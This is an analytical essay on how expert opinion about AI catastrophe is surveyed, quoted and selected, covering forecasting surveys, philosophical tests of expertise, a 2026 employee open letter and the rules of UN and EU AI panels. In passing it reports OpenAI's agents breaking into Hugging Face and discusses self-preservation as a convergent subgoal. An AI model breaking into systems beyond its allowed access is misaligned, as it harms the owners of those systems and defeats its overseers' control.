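The word "catastrophic" also changes meaning between surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. A catastrophe in this survey could be the loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so the result is less alarming than it looks next to AI Impacts' 10%.

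Small polls need the same checks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and that 22.3% thought AGI already existed. That is 23 people, and even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 14% to 30%. We would also need to know how Cybernews found its respondents before generalising from them.

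A month later the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause humanity's "downfall" before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one Swedish university. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate. An average would have to leave out this third group, even though their view is also an expert opinion.

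### How well experts have forecast AI

Experts' dates for future AI depend heavily on how researchers ask, so quoting only one figure can make experts sound bold or cautious. In AI Impacts' newest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and every *occupation* by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap in 2023, between 2047 and 2116, and don't know what explains it. They also found that respondents given a probability and asked for a year expected machines to master every task in 17 years, while those given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34.

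The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") and members of the public so that it can compare their forecasts with events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

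Some of the panel's questions resolve much sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some respondents could have seen it before answering.

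The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November tests an older forecast. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's top quartile of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the bottom quartile gave 30%. If Claude's part in the proof counts as substantial help, this happened about 14 years before the deadline. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The top quartile's score is 0.19², or about 0.04, and the bottom quartile's is 0.7², or 0.49. One event can't show who forecasts well in general, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But anyone who gave 30% by 2040 must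 have thought it very unlikely by 2026.

AI Impacts' respondents were also too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the six exceptions, but AI did it after three years.

Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress, or at least haven't always thought so. Respondents moved their predictions later for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023. Since then, the errors that matter most to the public argument have mainly been predictions of slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in a separate 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to treat experts' late dates for AGI with some suspicion, but it is little help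 in judging their probabilities of extinction, which no outcome has yet tested.

The panel's results are also easy to misquote. Wladawsky-Berger repeats a finding that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute actually asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out, as shown in the forum post about the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, and the comments below it.

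The 23% figure is compatible with anything from a 0% to a 46% chance that most of the panel will describe progress as rapid. If an expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", she gives no chance to a majority choosing it. If she instead thinks there is a 46% chance that just over half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, the average share she expects is also about 23%.

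### Whether worried experts know more

Some campaigners say experts disagree because the sceptics haven't read the research on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some support for this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated how well they knew various terms, then how far they agreed with statements about AI.

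"Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

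The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With 111 people, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. The abstract also understates the experts' familiarity with the concept. It says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little.

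Even if the correlation is real, it could arise without knowledge changing anyone's mind. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field acknowledges that worried people who know about AI safety may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. He recruited most of his safety researchers from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

A few such people can have a large effect on a small sample. Field's percentages for people's jobs fit a total of 86 respondents, including eight safety researchers. Every average he reports for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so those figures probably come from only seven people. On a five-point scale, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, which makes the correlation between doing safety work and holding that view about −0.42. If they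 also scored two points higher on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.4, the correlation between safety work and familiarity would be about 0.41. Then, even if familiarity made no difference within either group, the whole sample would show a correlation between familiarity and that view of −0.42 × 0.41, or about −0.17, which is most of the −0.23 Field found.

Field's study also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned people one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect a good explanation to have some effect. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22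 per passage, and a few minutes' reading teaches much less than knowing a field.

AI Impacts' data also count against the explanation that unfamiliarity keeps people calm. If it did, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given lower probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the rest, but their median was the same. This isn't conclusive, because a median can hide differences and thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its literature. However, the evidence comes from a much larger survey that didn't recruit through a safety fellowship.

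Field's results show that respondents who knew more safety terms also tended to be more concerned, but self-selection could explain most of that link. The results don't establish that a sceptical researcher would worry if she read more, or that worried researchers merely picked up their opinions from a fellowship. To separate self-selection from the effect of learning about AI safety, someone could offer a course on it to a random half of a group of researchers who hadn't asked for one, and compare both halves' opinions a year later.

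## How disputants choose which experts to cite

People arguing about AI quote a few experts by name more often than they cite surveys of experts. Their readers then have to decide how much weight to give those experts, usually without the training to check their claims and often knowing that other experts disagree.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another. He suggests comparing the experts on their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and standing among people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. All of these are less useful when the field is divided.

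Laypeople usually can't judge the technical premises of an expert's argument. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He is more wary of judging by speed and fluency, since a practised debater can seem better informed than she is. In a long-running dispute, both sides have had years to prepare answers to every objection, so even a full set of replies is weak evidence of expertise.

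Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign against building superintelligence, yet their page *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, which accompanies their book, advises readers to assess the arguments for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors considered this approach unpromising because experts' training gives them a large advantage over novices. Readers can still check parts of an argument that need no training, such as whether a survey asked the question that a headline says it did.

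Credentials are easier to check, but they can't settle a dispute between people who all have them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research that led to today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses those dangers. Someone can also be brilliant at research on neural networks, which the award recognised, without being good at predicting what AI will do to society.

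Counting the experts on each side helps little if the split is fairly even, and Goldman wouldn't automatically follow a clear majority either. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't find the creationists more credible, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders' opinions. Evidence of bias is useful if only one expert has a reason to mislead us, but most prominent people in the AI debate have a company, a research grant, a book or a reputation at stake.

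Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, we can infer that they know something we don't, without becoming astronomers. We can check forecasts of next year's benchmark scores in a similar way, but not forecasts of human extinction, and a person who is good at predicting scores may be no better than others at predicting catastrophes.

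### Walton's six questions

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, argues that we should question experts rather than just decide whether to trust them. He treats an expert's statement as a reason to accept a claim for now, and gives six questions that could undermine that reason.

| Question | Difficulty when experts disagree |
|---|---|
| How credible is this person as an expert? | Both sides have people with excellent credentials |
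| Is the claim within their field? | The two sides may disagree about which field it belongs to |
| What did they say that implies the claim? | An accurate quotation doesn't show that the expert is right |
| Are they personally reliable? | Each side can point to the other's interests |
| Do other experts agree? | Some do and some don't, whichever side we ask about |
| What evidence do they have? | Both sides have some, and a layperson may be unable to weigh it |

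Walton also argues that if a reader asks what evidence an expert has, whoever cited the expert has to provide it or give up the argument. But a reader who suggests that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, has to support that suggestion. When two equally well-supported experts contradict each other, their arguments cancel out, and Walton would turn to the standard of proof the decision requires. For example, a government might want strong evidence before it bans a technology, but much less before it pays for research into its dangers.

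Walton's questions are hard to ask about unnamed experts, and he lists citing them among the most common problems in everyday arguments. The abstract of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, opens with "Many experts argue". On the other side, Etzioni's 2016 headline began "No, Experts Don't Think". Abstracts and headlines have little room for names, but someone who reads no further can't tell who these experts are or how many others disagree.

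*Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that the questions also assume we can recognise an expert in the relevant area. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare argument "an expert says so, therefore it's true" and ignores the questions that should accompany it. That is a fair reply about the form of the argument, but if Mizrahi's evidence applies to forecasts about AI, asking good questions may expose a weak forecast without giving us a better one.

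### What a hand-picked list proves

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and 60% would endorse a claim if it were true, but only 20% if it were false. A campaigner publishes a list of 20 experts who endorse it. She could have found 20 names among the 600 endorsers if the claim is true or the 200 if it is false, so the list is not evidence for the claim. Her opponent could also list 20 experts who reject it.

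Now suppose a pollster chooses 20 of the experts at random and 12 of them endorse the claim. To see how strongly this favours the claim, we divide the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false:

(0.6 / 0.2)¹² × (0.4 / 0.8)⁸ = 3¹² / 2⁸ ≈ 2,076

The poll therefore favours the claim by about 2,000 to 1. Someone who had thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against it should now think it about twice as likely to be true as false. Even eight endorsers out of 20 would favour the claim by 1.6 to 1, so a poll can be evidence for a claim when most of the experts reject it.

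These figures depend on how well experts can tell whether the claim is true. If 50% of them would endorse it even if it were false, 12 endorsers out of 20 would favour it by only 1.5 to 1. Nobody knows the real percentages for claims about AI catastrophe, so a poll of randomly chosen experts on that subject is much weaker evidence than the first calculation might suggest.

The calculation also assumes that the experts make up their own minds. Goldman gives a formula for two experts, X and Y, who both endorse a hypothesis H:

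P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

With the original percentages, X's endorsement favours H by 3 to 1. If Y judges independently, her endorsement triples the odds to 9 to 1. If she always repeats X, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If she repeats X half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, her probability of endorsing H after X does is 0.8 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, which brings the odds to 4 to 1. Y's agreement adds support for H only if she is more likely to agree with X when he is right than when he is wrong. If she agrees with him 40% of the time in both cases, her agreement adds nothing.

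The result of a poll can reverse if the experts on one side are all repeating one colleague. If the 12 endorsers were doing this, their endorsements together would favour the claim by only 3 to 1, and with eight independent dissenters the poll would count against the claim by about 85 to 1. Experts who influence one another can still add evidence. In Goldman's example, a scientist hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections that the colleague missed, and agrees only after finding that the objections fail.

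### Famous names and convenient fields

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case by citing Hinton, whose "independent personal assessment", they say, puts the chance of AI killing everyone at over 50%. They also name LeCun and Andrew Ng as scientists who disagree. They then ask readers to imagine physicists who can "grow" nuclear bombs without understanding them, while two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn of disaster. That fraction apparently comes from three laureates. Even if those three were a random sample with the percentages above, a two-to-one split would favour the claim by only 4.5 to 1.

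Doubters also pick out eminent individuals. Etzioni's 2016 article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. We can't infer from this remark what the other 79 fellows in Etzioni's survey thought of Bostrom.

Disputants can also define the field so that their opponents fall outside it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) puts AI researchers who doubt the danger under the heading "Wrong Experts", because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. He compares them to a specialist in cement who gives advice on where to put emergency exits. He has a point, but it also applies to the open letters signed by "thousands of leading practitioners" that he cites as proof of a consensus that AI risk matters.

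Some people who doubt the risk from AI dismiss safety researchers for not being programmers. Yampolskiy's list of doubters' objections includes "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders", which would exclude many of the people who have thought most about the risk.

Safety researchers tend to agree with each other about AI risk whatever the truth is, and so do AI developers. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to take up AI safety, and people who think it harmless are probably more willing to build it. Suppose 95% of safety researchers would call the risk serious if it were, and 90% would do so even if it weren't. Each researcher who called it serious would then raise the odds that it is by a factor of only about 1.06. They might still be right, but we would have to look at their evidence to find out.

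### "Pacing the Frontier" and its signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The rise doesn't show that support grew, because a petition keeps collecting signatures while it is open.

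AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the letter as "signed by over 1,000 frontier AI employees", without giving the total number of such employees. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly mention that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on AI risk, though they cite surveys in a footnote. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, includes rough employee totals, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn.

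| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The 4.2% is a minimum level of support. The other 95.8% don't necessarily disagree, any more than people who ignore a survey do. The employee counts also presumably include salespeople and lawyers. Another objection on Yampolskiy's list is that most AI researchers aren't worried, and doubters who say this also need a count of people who answered the question.

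An open letter is good evidence that some members of a group hold a view. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed this one, so outsiders are not the only people who want a way to slow AI down. Mowshowitz thinks that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. That matters if senior staff know more about what is coming, but they are also the people campaigners would try hardest to recruit. If colleagues persuaded each other to sign, the thousand signatures are not all independent judgements.

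### Old views and missing conditions

The letter asks for tools that could slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes this distinction, describing tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The headline and opening sentence of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) omit this distinction, though the next sentence gives the actual request.

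Supporters can exaggerate the letter too. Mowshowitz explains the distinction carefully, but he also writes that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next". The letter contains nothing so strong, and he praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao thinks we must slow down to survive. Someone could make the letter sound desperate by quoting only Gao, or merely prudent by quoting only Ball. Etzioni dropped a condition in the doubters' favor in 2016, when he turned "more than 25 years" into "not a threat".

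Quotations can also go out of date. Sam Altman was a leading proponent of faster AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". A doubter who still cites him as an opponent of slowing down is citing a view he has since qualified, although he did not call for a slowdown. In 2021, Yampolskiy illustrated experts' scepticism with a 2009 AAAI panel that doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion". He gives the panel's date, but a 2016 survey had since found that the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

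It is easier to tell whether an expert's opinion is out of date if we know what the opinion depended on. Walton describes a marble statue that a museum had bought as ancient Greek. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, concluded that its surface could only have formed over many centuries, so no forger could have made it. Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, later produced the same kind of change in a laboratory, and Margolis confirmed her result. A disputant can still easily quote Margolis's original conclusion, even though Kastner's result removed the reason for believing it.

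### Discounting only the other side's interests

Yampolskiy argues that AI developers have an unquestionable conflict of interest, because their careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development. He compares them to tobacco companies that said cigarettes were safe. This is a reason to be cautious when a developer dismisses the danger of AI. But some safety researchers would lose their funding if people stopped believing in the danger, which he doesn't discuss in that passage.

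Critics of the July letter discounted its signatories' warnings instead. In the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, complains that some people answer every call for AI regulation with "they want regulatory capture!" or "they're hyping the capabilities of their products!" He replies that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. That answers an accusation of lying, but Goldman notes that interests can also distort sincere opinions. O'Callahan then suspects that the critics object partly out of fear, which is the same kind of guess about motives that he objects to.

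If a critic cites a developer's financial stake to dismiss him both when he denies the danger and when he warns of it, nothing the developer could say would count as evidence. The critic should explain why the stake makes one of these statements more likely than the other. Denying danger protects sales and helps avoid regulation. Warning of it might advertise a product's power or lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, but it might also lead to rules that hurt the developer. The direct financial incentive to deny danger seems stronger, so I would give somewhat more weight to a developer's warning than to his reassurance.

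It would be better to measure the effect of interests than to guess at it. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor research on the drugs they expect to do well. A similar comparison of AI researchers at companies, universities and safety organisations would at least show whether their opinions differ in the direction critics suspect.

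### When it is reasonable to choose

Selecting experts can be sensible because some know much more about the question than others. Suppose three specialists would each independently endorse a claim with probability 80% if it were true and 10% if it were false. If all three endorsed it, their endorsements would favour the claim by 8³, or 512 to 1. The earlier poll of 20 experts who could barely tell whether the claim was true favoured it by only 1.5 to 1, so a writer could quote the three specialists and leave out the poll without misleading anyone.

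But the writer would have to choose the specialists for their knowledge, whatever their conclusions, and report any who disagreed. In AI, it is hard to agree on who the specialists are. Researchers who study catastrophic risk know the arguments best, but many chose the subject because they were already worried. Choosing people by their record on forecasts whose outcomes are known would partly solve this, because both sides can check that record.

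Giving each side equal time can also misstate the balance of opinion. A debate with one speaker per side makes a field split 95 to 5 look evenly divided, and it tends to leave out the middle. The median researcher in AI Impacts' newest survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so a debate between someone who says 90% and someone who says almost zero includes nobody with a typical view. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares summarises the disagreement as being between experts who give "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance" of destroying civilization, which leaves out LeCun and others who think the danger is negligible.

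### What the experts disagree about

A reader who can't decide which expert to trust can still find out where the experts' arguments diverge. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled some other disagreement.

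On existential risk, the study compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements between them were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

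This is a reason to doubt part of Yudkowsky and Soares' argument. They say that experts in a mature field don't disagree like this about how a machine operates, and that nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists would have agreed that a thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe. But that is a judgement about what a war would do, and the same scientists could have disagreed about whether one was likely, however well they understood the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares' explanation fits the disagreements about causes better, since LeCun and Yampolskiy do seem to differ over how advanced AI would behave.

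The percentages describe arguments by guests whom one podcast host chose, and those arguments may not be typical of the field. They also compare what guests said in separate interviews, and two guests who talked to each other might find that they disagreed about something else. The models had to supply an unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later classification of disagreements. The low share of factual disputes may partly reflect how people argue, since speakers tend to mention facts that they expect listeners to accept.

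Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whether any of the arguments were sound, but their results can help a reader choose what to ask. Someone who quotes LeCun's reassurance or Yampolskiy's warning should be able to say why they think an AI failure would or wouldn't be recoverable, and what evidence would change their mind.

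## How hearings, panels, courts and newsrooms choose experts

Campaigners can quote any expert who agrees with them, but public bodies usually have rules about whom they hear. Those rules affect what we can infer from an expert's presence. A panel member may be there because a government nominated her, while an expert witness in a lawsuit is there because one side expects her to help it win.

### The rules of three AI panels

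The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report for governments. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act advises the officials who enforce that law and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, can formally alert them to systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it around the time of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair.

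The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the UN panel, required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to choose people with "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields" while balancing regions, genders and levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The UN's FAQ on the panel reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Neither document explains how UN officials weighed expertise against the other criteria.

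On 1 June, the European Commission announced the appointment of the EU panel's 60 members (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). In its call for applicants, the Commission had asked for up-to-date "scientific, socio-technical or technical expertise" (European Commission, 2025). At least 48 of the members, or four-fifths, must come from EU or associated countries, so the panel is less international than the UN's, as we would expect of a body that helps to enforce EU law.

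The two panels differ most in how they treat company employees. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the EU's rule that an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term. The EU also publishes its experts' declarations of interests. The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but it doesn't specify which conflicts would disqualify someone, and it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

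The International AI Safety Report gives much more power to one person, the chair, who appoints the writers and has the final say on the text. Governments nominate a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts. These rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), covered the first report, and the UK planned to review them before any later one.

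| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report, first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | European Commission | Chair picks writers, governments nominate advisers |
| Number | 40 | 60 | 31 national advisers and one from the UN |
| AI company staff | Can be members | Can't be members | No rule against them |
| Interests | Members disclose them to the UN | Public declarations | Report should be open about contributors' interests |
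| Disagreement | Resolution sets no procedure | Panel adopts its own voting rules | Advisers can record dissent in a footnote or appendix |

Interest groups also try to influence what counts as expertise. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the UN to include experts who could offer views on "pro-innovation approaches to AI governance". A panel needs people who disagree, but we learn little from a member's opinion if officials chose her because she holds it, whether she favours light regulation or expects catastrophe.

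### Objections to the UN panel's members and funders

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative objected to the panel as an institution, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate, so citing the US vote as a judgement on the 40 members' competence would be a mistake.

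Ukraine objected to one member, Russia's nominee Andrei Neznamov. Its representative mentioned his links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and warned of a conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Sberbank job sounds narrower than managing the bank, but Sberbank develops AI models, so he still has an interest in what the panel writes about them. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so the result doesn't show how much support any one member had.

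Governments also disagreed about their own influence on the panel. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, which richer countries firmly opposed. He represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so his account is firsthand but comes from one side. He reports much wider agreement on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the US.

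The panel's first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for their support. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and doesn't declare individual members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assesses.

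A critic who thinks a tie to a donor affected the report should be able to point to a passage that favours the donor and is hard to justify from the evidence. The UN could make this easier by publishing members' declarations of interest and a record of who stayed out of which discussions.

### What happens when panel members disagree

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". But the same page says the report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

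Tucker and colleagues object that this hides disagreements that readers need to see, and they ask the panel to define consensus. Suppose consensus meant that 32 of the 40 members agreed. A statement with 32 supporters would look the same as one with 40, while one with 31 would be left out, even though the panel hadn't rejected it. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a danger or benefit can't be significant because the UN report omits it.

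When the Assembly appointed the panel, the UK's representative asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. They had little time for this. They first met in March 2026 and finished the report about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment, which allows much more review, but AI changes too quickly for a report on that schedule to be useful.

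The IPCC also has governments approve its summary line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken inconvenient findings. The UN's FAQ says that the AI panel's findings need no UN approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the report by a two-thirds vote and the report would include notes of dissent. The council's amendments might have made governments more willing to accept the report, but also made it less independent.

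The rules for the first International AI Safety Report allowed advisers nominated by governments to record dissent, but gave no similar right to the scientists who wrote the text. A lack of recorded dissent in such a report doesn't prove that all the writers agreed.

The EU panel adopts its procedures by a simple majority of members, so 31 of the 60 could decide them. The European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) also allows voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects before a deadline. This saves time but counts members who haven't read the proposal as supporters. Anyone who cites a decision by the panel should find out whether members voted for it or just didn't object.

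Two panels that agree may not have reached their conclusions independently. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites a 2025 update he led for the Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews. Tucker and colleagues also think the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

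### Witnesses before legislators

Legislators usually choose the witnesses for their hearings. In the US Congress, the majority party controls most invitations. House rules entitle the minority to call some witnesses, but neither party has to pick people who are representative of their field. In May 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. Two of the three worked for companies that sell AI, but because the senators chose whom they wanted to question, that proportion isn't evidence of how opinion divides among researchers.

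The UN Security Council has similar freedom, because its rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the Council in September 2026. They were an obvious choice for questions about their companies' plans and which safeguards they would accept. But they have a great deal of money at stake in whether AI is considered dangerous enough to need new laws, so the Council would need to hear from others on that question as well.

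Legislators can get inside knowledge of AI companies from former employees. The witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk in October 2026 included people from the laboratories and recently departed employees, according to the news station KSAT. Former employees may be able to describe how a company handled a failed safety test, which an outside academic would have no way of knowing. But some still own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

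Former employees who testify are also unlikely to be typical of those who left. Suppose 100 people leave a laboratory in a year, five of them because they think it is reckless. A council that invites three of those five will hear unanimous alarm, even if the other 95 left for better pay. What the three report may still be true and important. The council can check it by asking for documents and the names of others who were present, which is much easier when the testimony describes a specific event rather than a general impression of the company.

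### Experts whom lawyers hire

In an American civil case, each side normally hires its own experts, so nobody expects them to be neutral. The other side can cross-examine them, and gets a report beforehand giving each expert's reasons, fee and recent testimony. That is more than the UN panel's first report discloses about any of its members.

The judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert can qualify through experience as well as formal education. The side that calls her must show that, more likely than not, her knowledge will help decide the case, she has enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably. Since the Supreme Court's Daubert decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether other people can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists generally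 accept it.

A judge who applied this rule to claims about AI would probably treat METR's time horizons differently from a probability of extinction. METR can say which tasks it used, how it scored them and how uncertain the result is, and another team could repeat the work. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% usually can't name a method with a known error rate, so a judge might exclude her estimate however eminent she is. Excluding the estimate wouldn't show that it was wrong, and a legislature deciding whether to fund safety research could reasonably want to hear it, because a legislature doesn't need the kind of proof a court does.

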